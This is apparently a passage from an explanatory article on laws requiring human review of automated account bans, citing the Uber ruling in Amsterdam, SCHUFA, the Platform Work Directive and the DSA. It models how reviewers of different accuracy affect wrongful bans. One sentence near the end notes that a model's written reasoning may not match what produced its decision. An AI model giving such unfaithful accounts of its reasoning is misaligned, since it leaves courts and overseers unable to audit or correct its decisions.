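Brazil's data protection law gives people the right to request a review of decisions that a company bases solely on automated processing and that affect their interests. When Congress passed the law in 2018, it required a human to carry out the review. The government removed that requirement before the law took effect. Congress tried to restore a version of it in 2019, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed it, and the veto stood.

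Brazilian law lets users request a review of an automated ban, but the company may use software for the review too. Meta offered human review to the presidential campaigns in October 2026 under an electoral court's order, not this law, and the offer did not extend to ordinary users.

### When does a human decision count?

A company could try to satisfy any of these laws by having an employee click "approve" on everything the software proposes, but a Dutch court has rejected a version of this. Drivers whom Uber had dismissed for alleged fraud sued in the Netherlands, and Uber replied that its staff had reviewed their cases. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal found in 2023 that this human involvement was little more than symbolic, so the GDPR's rule on automated decisions applied.

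Later that year, the EU's Court of Justice reached a related conclusion about SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates credit scores. The court held that the score itself can be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. By the same logic, if a moderator nearly always follows a model's score, that score may legally count as an automated decision.

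The Platform Work Directive requires platforms to give the people who oversee their automated systems the training and authority to override the systems' decisions, and it protects those people from punishment for doing so. A reviewer who has 20 seconds per case and must justify every override in writing lacks that authority in practice. The DSA's phrase "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" is looser. A company might read it as allowing staff to supervise a system without opening individual complaints. The same sentence also rules out decisions made "solely" by automated means, which makes that reading difficult, but the Commission hasn't tested it against Meta.

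Even a sincere reviewer may not help much. Agarwal and colleagues cite a natural experiment at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, where 5 to 10 percent of draft decisions went at random to an additional quality review. The review had no appreciable effect on how often cases later came back on appeal. They also warn that second reviewers, like auditors, can miss the same problems the system misses.

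Suppose that software proposes to close 10,000 accounts and is wrong about 400 of them. The table compares four imaginary reviewers.

| Reviewer | Innocent accounts saved | Offenders let go | Proposals approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 400 | 0 | 96.0% |
| Rushed but attentive | 120 | 96 | 97.8% |
| Barely looks | 20 | 96 | 98.8% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |

If closing an innocent person's account does four times as much harm as leaving an offender's account open, the rushed reviewer is clearly worth having, but the one who barely looks does slightly more harm than good. A rule that only requires a person to be present can therefore make decisions worse.

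The table also shows that approval rates are a poor test of whether review is real. The perfect reviewer approves 96 percent of proposals and the nearly useless one approves 98.8 percent, so an outsider who didn't know the software's error rate couldn't tell them apart. A better test would be to slip cases with known answers into the queue and count how many wrongful bans the reviewers catch. None of these laws specifically requires platforms to run such a test or publish the result.

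The case for requiring human review is strongest for serious penalties. One reason to require it is that platforms are unlikely to keep human reviewers voluntarily. Agarwal and colleagues at Meta state that automated systems decide "essentially every eligible item" within their scope unless the law requires human review or oversight. Without a legal duty, a company that promises human review in a blog post can drop that promise whenever it likes.

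Requiring human review also gives a company a reason to propose fewer weak cases, because someone would have to spend, say, five minutes on each. Software can close another thousand accounts at almost no cost, so the company has little reason to hesitate over doubtful ones. A court or regulator can also ask a human reviewer what they looked at and why they rejected the user's explanation. This is much harder to establish with a model, because its written reasoning may not match what produced its decision.

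Requiring human review before every penalty would be impractical, but Facebook could manage it for the accounts where mistakes do the most harm. In the first half of 2025, it closed roughly 11,600 accounts a day in the EU for reasons other than account integrity and fraud. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take about 130 full-time staff. Dangerous accounts couldn't stay active while awaiting review, so the law would have to let software freeze an account for a few hours until someone had checked it. The Platform Work Directive doesn't allow even a temporary automated freeze for workers, because it requires a person to decide suspensions as well as account closures.
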